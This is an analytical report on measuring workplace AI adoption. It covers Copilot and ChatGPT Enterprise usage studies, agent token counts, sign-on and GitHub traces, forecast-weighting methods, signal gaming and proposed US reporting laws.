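An early experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot measured how often people use a tool their employer has bought for them. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers, chosen at random, received a license.

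The median worker with a license used Copilot in 39% of weeks. One in ten never used it, and 1.6% used it every week. Weekly use peaked at 55% of license holders when the firms first handed out the licenses and settled at about 37% in the last two months.

The average share of weeks in which license holders used the tool ranged from 6.3% to 75% across firms. A company with 300 licenses, the most a firm could buy at the time, would have about 19 users in an average week at the lowest rate and 225 at the highest, but the vendor would count 300 seats in both cases.

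The employer alone explained about 26% of the variation in how often individuals used Copilot. Workers' earlier habits in email, meetings and documents explained 12%, and industry explained less than 5%. An analyst therefore can't reliably estimate how many people at a firm use Copilot by multiplying its licenses by an industry's average usage rate. Dillon and colleagues suggest that training or management may account for the differences between firms, but they had no data on either.

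Use of today's Copilot may be higher, because the product was new at the time and the median participant had only one close colleague with a license. But these firms were interested enough to join a study, so use at other firms may be lower. Three of the study's four authors worked at Microsoft.

Frequent use did not necessarily change how people worked together. Using Copilot in at least half of the weeks cut the time workers spent on email by 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. Workers were most likely to use Copilot during video meetings, but their time in meetings did not measurably change. An employee can change their own email habits but needs colleagues' cooperation to change meetings.

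### Active users and newer Copilot records

Microsoft's usage report for customers defines an active user as a license holder who tried a Copilot feature during the chosen period, which can be 7, 30, 90 or 180 days. Longer periods can give much higher figures. If every employee used Copilot in 39% of weeks, scattered at random, each would have an 86% chance (1 − 0.61⁴) of using it at least once in four weeks. The company could truthfully report that 39% of its staff were active weekly or that 86% were active monthly.

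Newer claims about Copilot are hard to interpret for this reason. Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) reports that conversations per user nearly doubled in a year and that customers now take days instead of months to exceed 80% monthly active use. The imaginary company would pass that threshold too. Microsoft did not publish the number of conversations per user or the share of customers that reach 80%. According to an estimate in Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere but barely anyone bought it*, the paid product had only 4 to 6 million weekly users.

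In *AI in the Enterprise*, Microsoft researchers Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled about 5.5 million sessions in Copilot's chat window. They estimated that 82 to 89% of use was for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT. In one week of February 2026, looking up information and refining existing text made up almost 60% of requests. Even at consulting firms that the researchers selected for their heavy use of Copilot, almost half of the kinds of work that consultants do were missing from the records.

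These records can't be used to update the 39% figure from the experiment. Counts and colleagues report how activity divides among tasks, not how often each license holder uses the product, and they combine paying customers with users of the free version. They also exclude data that Microsoft must keep in the European Union.

Time spent in AI tools is another measure of depth. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) cites figures from ActivTrak, which sells work-monitoring software. In its data, 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or under 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. From one quarter to the next, 82% of users kept using AI, but only about 2% used it enough for ActivTrak to consider it consistently embedded in their work. A high retention rate can therefore coexist with very light use. However, time in the tool understates AI's role when an employee spends one minute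 giving an agent a task that takes the agent an hour.

### Growth among existing customers

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that organizations buy and manage for their staff. It links customers' weekly use to their purchase dates. For parts of the sample, the data also include job titles, automated labels for the task in each message, and the financial accounts of US listed companies. OpenAI employs three of the five authors and paid the other two as contractors.

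Total output tokens grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had already bought the product by June 2025, output tokens grew nearly fourfold. These firms accounted for all of the June total, so they contributed about half of the growth (almost three times the June total, out of an increase of six times).

A count of adopting firms would miss that half, because it already included those firms in June. Weighting the count by employment would not help, because the firms' share of employment does not rise when their staff use AI more.

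Use accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of customers, whether they had bought the product two years earlier or only recently. If firms had just needed a fixed time to learn the product, earlier buyers would have accelerated first. Chatterji and colleagues infer that something affected all customers at once, possibly a better model or a new feature. Forecasting heavy use by adding a standard delay to the purchase date would therefore be risky.

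The share of US firms using AI also began to rise faster in the spring of 2026, so heavier use by existing customers may have slightly preceded wider adoption. But a single improvement in the technology could have caused both, and the OpenAI figures for March appeared only in August, too late to serve as an early indicator.

The records also show who used the product within organizations. Six months after purchase, managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly active users at the average firm, and engineers and other technical staff about 11%. Early-career workers made up only 7%, but sent roughly eight or nine more messages a week each than the average active user at the same firm. Because Chatterji and colleagues don't know how many people each firm employs in each role, they can't calculate what share of managers or engineers use the product.

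Larger companies were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise but used it less per employee. An adoption rate that weights companies by number of employees would therefore overstate how much employees at larger companies use it.

### How agents change the token count

Output tokens measure how much text and code a model produces, which depends on the tool as well as the amount of work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined records of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. The research team consisted of OpenAI staff and paid contractors. In the four weeks to June 11, 2026, 17.3% of active users with business or enterprise accounts used Codex, but it produced 63.3% of the output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT combined.

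The average Codex user thus generated about ten times as many tokens in Codex as the average active user did in ChatGPT. If another 17.3% of users started using Codex as heavily, total output would rise by more than 60%, even with no new users or firms.

ChatGPT still produced the overwhelming majority of tokens in those data, so agents do not explain the sevenfold growth to March. But token counts after March will increasingly reflect the switch to agents, so an analyst should track agent and chat tokens separately.

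### What came before the purchase

Chatterji and colleagues also compared US listed companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise with companies that did not. In 2024, the median buyer had revenue of about $2.3 billion and spent $113 million on research and development (R&D). The median non-buyer had revenue of $210 million and spent $9.9 million on R&D. Both figures are about 11 times as large for buyers, so the difference in R&D may largely reflect company size.

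The more useful comparison takes size and industry into account and looks at what companies had invested by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Besides R&D, it uses selling, general and administrative expenses, which include items such as management, marketing and staff training. Economists treat this spending as a rough measure of investment in how a company is organized. Chatterji and colleagues added up past spending and reduced the total by 20% a year, on the assumption that old investments lose value:

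stock this year = 0.8 × stock last year + spending this year

They calculated the R&D stock the same way, reducing it by 15% a year, then divided each stock by the number of employees. A company with twice the organizational stock per employee was about 1.4 percentage points more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise in a given year. For R&D, the difference was about 0.3 points.

These differences are probably underestimates, because the study included only a random sample of buyers, to protect OpenAI's sales figures, but did not sample other companies this way. The direction of the results is more reliable than their size. When Chatterji and colleagues excluded technology and other research-heavy industries, the estimate for organizational spending halved and was no longer statistically significant, while the R&D result held.

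An analyst could use past investment to list companies that are likely to adopt early, then check their filings or survey them. The list would contain many errors, because the investment measures, even combined with size, industry and other financial data, explained only about 6 to 8% of the variation in which companies bought the product. Such figures are usually low when few companies buy, however.

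Like past remote hiring, a company's 2021 stock is a fixed number, so it is of little use for predicting when the company will adopt AI. Updating the stock each year would hardly help, because most of it carries over from the year before.

The comparison also measures whether organizations bought one product, not whether they adopted AI in general. A company that gives all its staff Copilot or Anthropic's Claude counts as a non-adopter unless it is also an OpenAI customer. The study therefore understates how strongly investment predicts AI adoption if heavy investors tend to buy from other vendors, and overstates it if they particularly favor OpenAI.

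### Sign-on records

Companies that manage employee logins for other organizations can observe the adoption of AI products from many vendors. Okta, one such company, built its Enterprise AI Index using anonymized sign-on data from more than 20,000 organizations. The index covers 109 AI products from June 2022 to June 2026 and mainly counts how many organizations have an account for each one.

An organization usually connects an application to its login system when it officially introduces it, so these records should start at about the same time as approved use, but they lag unofficial use. Okta reports that formal deployment came after consumer use of ChatGPT, and that employees used personal accounts for work in the meantime.

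Account counts might change slightly earlier than user counts. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in enterprise accounts in March 2026 and in monthly active users a month later. This order would make sense if organizations set up a tool before inviting their staff, but it is a single case involving two vendors.

Okta's index is less informative about older software with added AI features. It includes Microsoft 365, but an employee who logs in to write a letter may never use Copilot. Okta also found that most organizations used more than one AI platform, but some of them may only have had two ordinary office products that now include AI. This makes the finding less reliable as evidence that records from any single vendor miss much of an organization's AI use. Okta publishes growth relative to the leading application rather than adoption rates, and its customers are not a representative sample of organizations.

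### AI-written code

Programmers leave public evidence of AI use that doesn't depend on vendors or survey answers. Many publish their work on GitHub, a site that stores software projects and records each set of changes as a "commit". In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written functions in the programming language Python. A function is a short block of code that performs one task.

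The training data needed human and AI code that did the same job. The human examples were mostly functions from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. To produce the AI versions, one language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description.

The classifier makes mistakes, so the team corrected its results with the error rates from known examples:

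AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In a hypothetical example, the classifier flags 34% of functions, catches 90% of AI code and wrongly flags 10% of human code. The corrected share of AI code is then (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 30%.

The final version of *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) covered more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. The share was about 5% in 2022, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*.

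The share of code written by AI tracks AI use as it happens, because people produce that code by using AI. The share jumped soon after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. It might also lead adoption by firms in general, since it reached 29% at the end of 2024, shortly before the official US adoption rate began to rise faster. However, this is only one case, and *Science* published the results more than a year after the data ended.

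The study tracked individuals working on public projects, not firms, and most company code is private. The classifier was trained on output from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so its error rates may not hold for newer models that write differently. Like Google Flu Trends, it would need continual recalibration.

Coding agents leave more direct traces, such as instruction files in a project or a credit in a commit. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched about 128,000 GitHub projects for these traces in *Agentic Much?*. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) gives an earlier estimate, and the follow-up study *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) gives a later one.

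| Date | Projects with traces of coding agents |
|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | 15–19% |
| February 21, 2026 | 22–29% |
| Early April 2026 | 26–33% |
| Early April 2026, projects created after August 2025 | 72–76% |

The rate among new projects is high partly because many of them were tools for AI agents. New projects are still a better guide to current practice than old ones, which may have had little recent work.

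An instruction file shows that somebody prepared a project for an agent. About 65% of the older projects with these files also had commits credited to an agent, which show that it did some work. The files could therefore appear slightly before regular use, but some of the other 35% may have used agents with the credits switched off.

The result also depends heavily on which traces an analyst looks for. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 commits by Anthropic's Claude Code when combining two methods, but only 28,154 when searching for the agent's own account as the author. Codex was the most common agent in pull requests, which are proposals to add code to a project, but was almost absent from commits. If a vendor changed how its agent labels its work, measured use could therefore rise or fall sharply even if actual use stayed the same.

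## How governance monitoring can weight the signals

Regulators, statistical offices and research teams that monitor AI usually follow several signals, which often conflict. How much weight each signal should get depends on the question, because the same signal can be good evidence on one question and nearly useless on another.

### Four questions that need different evidence

| Question | Evidence that should count most | Evidence that should only prompt a check |
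|---|---|---|
| How widespread is AI? | Representative surveys of firms and workers | Payments, job postings |
| Is growth turning? | Successive survey averages, firms' own forecasts | Payments, searches, news |
| Where is use deep? | Active users, repeated use, spending per employee | License counts, company statements |
| Are AI agents entering critical sectors? | Confirmed deployments at named operators | Announcements, job postings, vendors' totals |

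To estimate the level of AI adoption, a monitoring body needs evidence that represents all organizations. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag's June 2026 review for the Economic Innovation Group, reports estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 that range from 9% to 78%. Because the estimates vary so widely, the choice of source matters more than fine adjustments to the weights.

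A constant bias in an indicator does much less harm when monitors want to know whether growth is turning. For that purpose, it matters more that the indicator is prompt and smooth and has turned at the right times before.

AI agents are programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. A monitoring body would want to know early if hospitals, banks or power companies let them act on live systems, and averages can't show this. In a hypothetical country with 5 million firms, 500 such operators could all start using agents in the same month and raise the national adoption rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. The body needs a list of confirmed cases instead of a rate. US federal agencies publish similar inventories of their own AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) drew on these inventories and other records to show that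 adoption had sped up but a handful of large agencies accounted for most of the use.

### Weighting forecasts by their past errors

Where several signals each yield a forecast of the same number, the body can combine them. J. M. Bates and Clive Granger proposed the standard method in 1969, in a paper on airline passenger numbers reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010). They used the past errors of two sets of forecasts to set the weights, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. In its simplest form, each signal's weight is inversely proportional to its mean squared error (MSE):

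weight of signal i = (1 / MSEᵢ) / (1 / MSE₁ + … + 1 / MSEₙ)

Suppose three signals are used to forecast next year's adoption rate, with invented numbers. Typical error here means the square root of the mean squared error.

| Signal | Typical error (points) | 1 / error² | Weight | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' stated plans | 2 | 0.250 | 73% | 24% |
| Payments | 4 | 0.063 | 18% | 28% |
| Searches | 6 | 0.028 | 8% | 33% |

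The combined forecast is about 25.5%. Doubling a signal's typical error cuts its weight to a quarter relative to the others, so the searches barely affect the forecast. If the errors are unbiased and unrelated, the combination has a typical error of 1.7 points, slightly lower than that of the best signal alone.

### Why the calculated weights often disappoint

The errors of adoption signals are probably correlated, because a much-discussed new product can push up searches, news and trial subscriptions together. If each pair of errors in the example has a correlation of 0.5, the same weights give a typical error of about 2.3 points. The body would then be more accurate using firms' plans alone.

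A fuller version of the formula accounts for these correlations, but using it with six signals requires estimating six error sizes and 15 correlations. The record of comparable forecasts of AI adoption is far too short for that.

Short records are a problem even for the simple formula. If two signals are equally accurate and have unrelated, normally distributed errors, the formula still has a 31% chance of giving one of them at least three quarters of the weight after four forecasts each. The chance falls to about 2% after 20 forecasts each, but collecting 20 separate six-month forecasts takes ten years.

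A series break can also distort the weights. A program that compared US firms' forecasts from autumn 2025 with answers to the reworded Census question would record a 5-point error caused by the rewording. If the firms' three earlier errors had been 1 point each, this error would raise their mean squared error from 1 to 7 and cut their weight, relative to the other signals, to a seventh of what it was.

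A plain average of forecasts often does as well as one with estimated weights, or better, which forecasters call the "forecast combination puzzle". *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research and concludes that simple combinations are hard to beat. In a recent large forecasting competition, an equal-weight average came third for yearly series. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes work showing that estimated weights can be further from the best weights than equal weights are. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits Smith and Wallis with the explanation that estimating weights gains little if the best weights are close to equal.

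*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) argues that the puzzle isn't inevitable. It attributes the puzzle to how forecasters usually produce combinations, which leaves tests with little power to show that better weights improve forecasts. The paper recommends more efficient ways of estimating the weights where feasible, but they probably aren't feasible yet for AI adoption because there are so few comparable forecasts.

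Equal weights count a bad signal as much as a good one. In the three-signal example, with unrelated errors, a plain average has a typical error of 2.5 points, which is larger than the error from firms' plans alone. Wang and colleagues also warn that inaccurate forecasts can make a combined forecast worse. A sensible compromise is to leave out any signal that has not beaten a forecast based on the recent trend, and to average the rest equally until the record is much longer.

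That rule would currently leave very few signals to average. Firms' own forecasts have been more accurate than the trend in the few comparisons available, but in April 2026 the forecasts and the trend both fell short of the later US adoption rate by about the same amount. Because both were too low, no average of the two would have come closer than the better one.

### Anchoring a fast series to a representative survey

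A fast but biased series can still help if a slower, representative survey sets the level. The method is to start from the last survey result and add only the change in the fast series since then, scaled by how the two moved together in the past:

estimate now = last survey rate + b × (change in the fast series since the survey)

Suppose a yearly survey finds that 20% of firms use AI, up 4 points from the year before, while an index of payments rose 8 points over the same period. Then b, the survey's change divided by the index's change, is 4 / 8, or 0.5. If the index has risen another 6 points since the survey, the estimate is 20 + 0.5 × 6, or 23%. The index's level, whether 30% or 60%, does not affect the estimate. If the next survey gives 22%, the analyst restarts from 22% and lowers b.

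The method depends on b staying roughly constant, and it can fail when b changes, as it did with the Ramp AI Index in 2026. From November 2025 to March 2026, the index rose by about 5.4 points and the BTOS rate by 1.7 points, which makes b about 0.31. The index rose another 5.5 points by September. If the Census Bureau had suspended its survey between March and September, the anchored estimate for September would have been 19.0 + 0.31 × 5.5, or 20.7%. The actual rate was 23.8%. Extending the survey's winter trend would have given about 21.5%, so using the payment data would have made the estimate worse. Ramp revised its method in June, which may have affected the result.

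This is a single case, and anchoring is less necessary for a rate that the Census Bureau already publishes every two weeks. Anchoring should be more useful for detailed questions, where official survey results are slow to appear. Goldschlag notes that the Bureau used its larger Annual Business Survey in 2023 to ask about AI use from 2020 to 2022 and published the answers in autumn 2024.

Any error in the anchor also carries over into the anchored series. The St. Louis Fed points out that US worker surveys put AI use on the job at around 35 to 40% when the main firm survey put adoption at 5 to 7%. Anchoring the same payment data first to a worker survey and then to the firm survey would give two very different levels. When a statistical office rewords its question, it could protect the anchor by giving the old and new wordings to random halves of the sample for a few months. The difference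 between the halves in each industry would show how much of a jump comes from the wording.

### Signals that change because people watch them

A signal can also lose its value once organizations learn that someone is watching it. Suppose that 20 out of 100 companies use AI. Eighteen of them announce it, and so do eight companies that don't use it, so 69% of announcements (18 of 26) come from real users. Then investors start to reward these announcements, and 40 of the non-users make one. Now only 31% of announcements (18 of 58) come from real users, although the number of companies using AI hasn't changed.

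Announcements are easy to inflate because making one takes almost no money or effort, and research on "AI washing" suggests that companies have inflated them. Payments for a thousand licenses are much harder to fake, and regular use by a thousand employees is harder still. But even a measure that is hard to fake can become less reliable if enough depends on it. A company that promotes staff for heavy AI use will probably get some pointless use.

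Companies may also hide AI use when reporting it could cause them trouble. In 2025, New York began asking employers on its layoff notices whether the cuts were related to AI. No notice cited AI over the following year, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, 21% of all the cuts it recorded.

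The two counts cover different places and kinds of statements, but the gap between them is still large enough to matter. Executives who attribute layoffs to AI can present them to investors as progress, while giving the same reason on a government form may attract political attention. The number of job cuts AI caused could lie anywhere between the two counts. Giella quotes an employment lawyer who also blames the gap on a lack of guidance about what counts and whether employers have to answer.

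Confidentiality reduces the temptation to exaggerate AI adoption or hide it. A firm that answers the Census Bureau in confidence can't raise its share price by exaggerating, and it has less reason to fear the consequences of a truthful answer. A monitoring body should therefore avoid tying rewards or penalties directly to the data it uses to track adoption.

### A two-step rule

These problems suggest that a sharp rise or fall in an easily produced signal should prompt a closer look, but only evidence that is representative or hard to produce should change the official assessment.

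The body would decide in advance what counts as a surge, such as a departure from trend larger than 90% of past departures. A surge would trigger a short review with a deadline, in which staff check the latest survey results by industry, ask vendors about active users and call some of the organizations involved. The body would change its assessment only if a representative survey moved by more than its margin of error, or if records that are hard to fake showed the same change twice.

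There are two thresholds because a review costs much less than a new regulation. Suppose that missing a dangerous deployment would cost $2 million. A $20,000 review that would prevent the loss is worth doing if the chance of such a deployment is above 1% (20,000 / 2,000,000). A rule that would prevent the same loss but cost industry $1 million is worth adopting only if the chance is above 50%. Evidence that puts the chance between 1% and 50% therefore justifies the review but not the rule.

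In a hypothetical record covering several years, adoption accelerates on ten occasions. Easily collected signals surge before eight of them and another 30 times when no acceleration follows. The survey, which is the second step, then confirms seven of the eight real cases and wrongly confirms two of the 30 false ones. It removes 28 false alarms but also misses one real acceleration that the signals had caught.

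| | Act on cheap signals alone | Two-step rule |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 38 | 9 |
| Correct warnings | 8 (21%) | 7 (78%) |
| Accelerations missed | 2 | 3 |

The two-step rule avoids 28 false alarms but misses one more acceleration, and its correct warnings come later. Two of the accelerations had no surge before them, so the body also has to read its surveys on a fixed schedule, not only after a surge.

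Applied to past episodes, the rule has a mixed record. It would have handled the blockchain announcements of 2017 well, because reviewers would have found Gartner's survey, which showed almost no adoption.

After the release of ChatGPT, a governance body that waited for representative evidence would have missed more than a year of informal use, because nobody had yet collected any such evidence. Searches and news coverage surged within months, but the Census Bureau's biweekly figures on AI began only in September 2023 and were a poor guide to what employees were doing. According to Goldschlag's review, Bick and co-authors added questions on generative AI to a national survey of workers in 2024.

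A careless version of the rule would have raised a false alarm over the apparent decline at large firms in September 2025, because the decline appeared in a representative survey and was too large for simple sampling noise to explain easily. Requiring a second, independent confirmation would have prevented the false alarm. But no comparable figures were available for months afterwards, so confirmation of a real decline would have come very late.

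Delay is also likely when tracking a single industry, because even two six-survey averages may have to differ by more than 2 points to be distinguishable from noise. If adoption in an industry grows by 0.8 points a month, detecting any growth at that precision takes about three months, and detecting an acceleration takes longer.

That delay may be unacceptable for agents in critical sectors. In that case, the body should relax the second step and treat one confirmed deployment at an important operator as enough to change its assessment, without waiting for survey results to change.

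### What official bodies collect

Some governments already ask businesses about more than whether they use AI. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) draws on 3,503 telephone interviews with businesses between January 7 and April 21, 2026, followed by 50 in-depth interviews. It covers what businesses spend on AI, how long adoption took, what share of staff use it and how often, and how much they plan to invest. The answers about timescales could help researchers measure how long firms take to get from a decision to regular use, and a later survey could compare planned investment with actual spending.

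The survey's main limits are its sample size and the delay before publication. The 3,503 interviews give a national margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points either way before accounting for weighting, but a sector with 200 interviews would have a margin of about 7 points. The department published the results in October, when the answers were six to nine months old. This was only the second wave, so the survey allows just one comparison over time.

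Goldschlag argues that US statistical agencies already have most of what they need and should build on it. The review makes 11 recommendations, including asking about AI in the Annual Business Survey every year, adding AI questions to the monthly survey of job openings and layoffs, and linking firms' answers about AI to records of the workers they hire and lose.

The most useful proposal for tracking adoption is for AI companies to share customer records with the statistical agencies. The Census Bureau already matches lists of patent holders to its register of employers, and it could do the same with lists of AI customers. This would solve the worst problem with vendor data: nobody knows how a vendor's customers compare with other firms. Matched to the full register, the records would show what share of firms in each industry and size group buy AI, without a voluntary survey that nine in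 ten firms don't answer.

Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a "Generative AI Intensity Index" that would measure how much organizations use AI. Vendors would report how much output their models produce, converted into a common unit called normalized token equivalents and broken down by industry and region. Surveys would remain the benchmark, and a federal standards agency would define the units. *Counting AI* compares the index with GDPNow, the Atlanta Fed's running estimate of economic growth, which becomes more accurate as new data arrive. A surge of use in legal services, for example, might be an early sign of changes in the demand for lawyers.

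That warning is a hypothesis, since no such index exists to test. The common unit would also be hard to design, because an industry that switched from chatbots to agents could appear to have multiplied its AI use. Organizations that run open-weight models on their own computers would not appear in vendors' figures.

### US bills and state laws

Most US legislation on reporting concerns AI's effects on jobs and measures adoption only indirectly.

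| Measure | Who would report, and what | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Listed companies, federal agencies and some private companies: layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining due to AI, every quarter | Senate bill, November 2025; House version, June 2026 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Companies: AI adoption, voluntarily; employers: whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff | Senate bill, December 2025; hearing, July 2026 |
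| Workforce Transparency Act | AI vendors and their business customers: totals on how people use AI, voluntarily | Senate bill, April 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Employers: whether AI is responsible for a mass layoff | Signed September 2026; takes effect July 2027 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Employers: whether workforce cuts are connected with AI | In effect since October 2026 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Businesses with more than 50 employees: AI's effects on hiring and business practices, every year | Passed June 2026; awaiting signature in late August |

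Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes the PREPARE Act, which would also add AI questions to federal surveys and create a research hub in the Labor Department. At the Senate hearing, one witness asked for standard definitions so that figures from different sources could be compared. The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) is the source for the New York bill's reporting threshold. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), the bill's sponsors were still calling on the governor to sign it.

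The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would have employers report job changes that are "substantially due" to AI. An employer can count its layoffs but has to guess how many it would have made without AI. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a brief on six such bills, questions whether anyone can make that attribution reliably, and New York's empty layoff notices add to the doubt. Layoffs would also come after adoption, so the reports would be a poor leading indicator of it.

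The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring use, but its safeguards would weaken the data. Participants could submit only figures at least 91 days old, which is too late for early warning of a turning point in adoption. They could not submit anything covered by a customer's confidentiality agreement, which large organizations often negotiate, so the totals might omit much of the use that matters for adoption. The published figures also could not identify the participating companies, so outside analysts could not correct for the shift in totals if a large vendor joined or left.

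### Whether to make reporting mandatory

The argument for a legal duty is that voluntary data can be selective and stop at any time. A vendor can publish a measure while it is rising and drop it when it falls. Goldschlag also warns that a private company may stop producing a series that is no longer profitable. A legal duty would require every vendor to use the same definitions and publish on a fixed schedule.

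The burden depends heavily on who has to report. Firms with 50 or more workers make up about 5% of US firms but employ nearly three quarters of the workforce, so a threshold near New York's would exempt the great majority of firms. It would also miss most of the small firms that determine the firm-weighted rate, but a sample survey can cover those more cheaply. There are far fewer vendors than employers, and vendors already meter use for billing. Their main difficulty would be classifying customers by industry. Goldschlag expects that they lack the information to do this, which is another reason to let a statistical agency match the records.

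Confidentiality is a harder problem, because where an industry has only a few firms in a state, a published total can reveal what one of them does. The Census Bureau already withholds figures for this reason, and about 28% of the entries in the state-level BTOS tables are missing. Critical sectors often have few operators, so the public tables would probably lack figures for the sectors governments most want to monitor.

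On balance, there is a good case for requiring large AI vendors to file a short return with a statistical agency, covering only customer lists, active users, and separate figures for chat and agent use. The case for requiring employers to estimate how many jobs AI has changed is much weaker, because those estimates cost more to produce and are less reliable.

Statistical agencies collect vendor returns on the promise that nobody will use them against the firms concerned, so even complete returns would not tell a regulator which power company had given an agent control of live equipment. A separate, narrow duty should therefore require operators in critical sectors to notify their existing regulator before an agent can act on such systems. The cost should be modest because there are few operators and the event is easy to define. Operators would have an incentive to describe an agent as something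 else, so the regulator would also have to inspect some that report no agents.
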